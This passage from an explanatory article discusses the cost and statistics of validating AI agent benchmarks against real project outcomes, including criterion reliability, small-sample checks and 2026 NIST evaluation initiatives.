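A practical objection is that proper validation takes too much work. If two reviewers each spend ten hours on each of 40 projects, assessing a single agent takes 800 hours, or five months of an engineer's time. Validation is also slow. METR's larger trial with developers ran from August 2025 until its report in February 2026, and Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in that time.

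The criteria have errors of their own, too. Clients sometimes reject good work or overlook a fault. This weakens the correlation between an indicator and the criterion:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion)

If the reviewers' judgements have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect indicator will correlate with them at only 0.8, and an indicator with a true correlation of 0.6 will appear to have one of 0.48. Caban thinks that errors multiply across the stages of an agent test. If the choice of tasks loses 30% of the valid information, the simulated users 20% and the marking 25%, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban offers this as a rough guide rather than a proven law, and could not put a number on the marking stage for any of the benchmarks studied, partly because it often isn't measured. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed,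 26 reported no measure of agreement between markers that corrects for chance.

A noisy criterion is still usable if the tester knows how noisy it is. If two people review each project independently, the tester can estimate reliability from how well they agree. With a reliability of 0.64, dividing the observed correlation of 0.48 by √0.64 recovers the true 0.6. Averaging the two reviewers' judgements also reduces the noise.

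A new model doesn't always require a new full-size study. Once a tester has validated the relation between scores and finished projects, a small sample can show whether a new agent departs badly from it. Suppose an agent's score predicts success on 80% of projects, but it finishes only 2 of 10. If the prediction were right, a result that poor would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples. Ten projects are too few to detect a drop from 80% to 70%, but large errors are the greater danger to a firm about to stop supervising an agent. Someone who only wants to rank models can avoid much of this expense.

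Public bodies could also share the work of validation, and several began to do so in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March on a draft of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In response, researchers at Princeton University offered their findings on the reliability of AI agents (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

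In February, NIST published statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty of scores and demonstrated them on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. Future Ethics highlights the report's distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy in general. A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly is exactly 80% accurate on those questions. If they are a random sample of all the questions someone might ask, its general accuracy could plausibly be between about 74% and 86%.

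NIST started two more projects in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one of them, a draft framework that organisations can use to design their own assessments in four stages. In the other, NIST tests models on data that their developers have not seen, which reduces contamination. This testing starts with image analysis, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026), so it will not help the software firm soon.

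These efforts deal mainly with how to run tests and calculate scores. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions and says that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the benchmark measures. In July, an international network of government AI institutes issued a best-practice guide for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), but it doesn't cover interpreting results or testing agents. The software firm can use such guides to run its tests properly, but it will still have to find out for itself how many of its projects an agent can finish.
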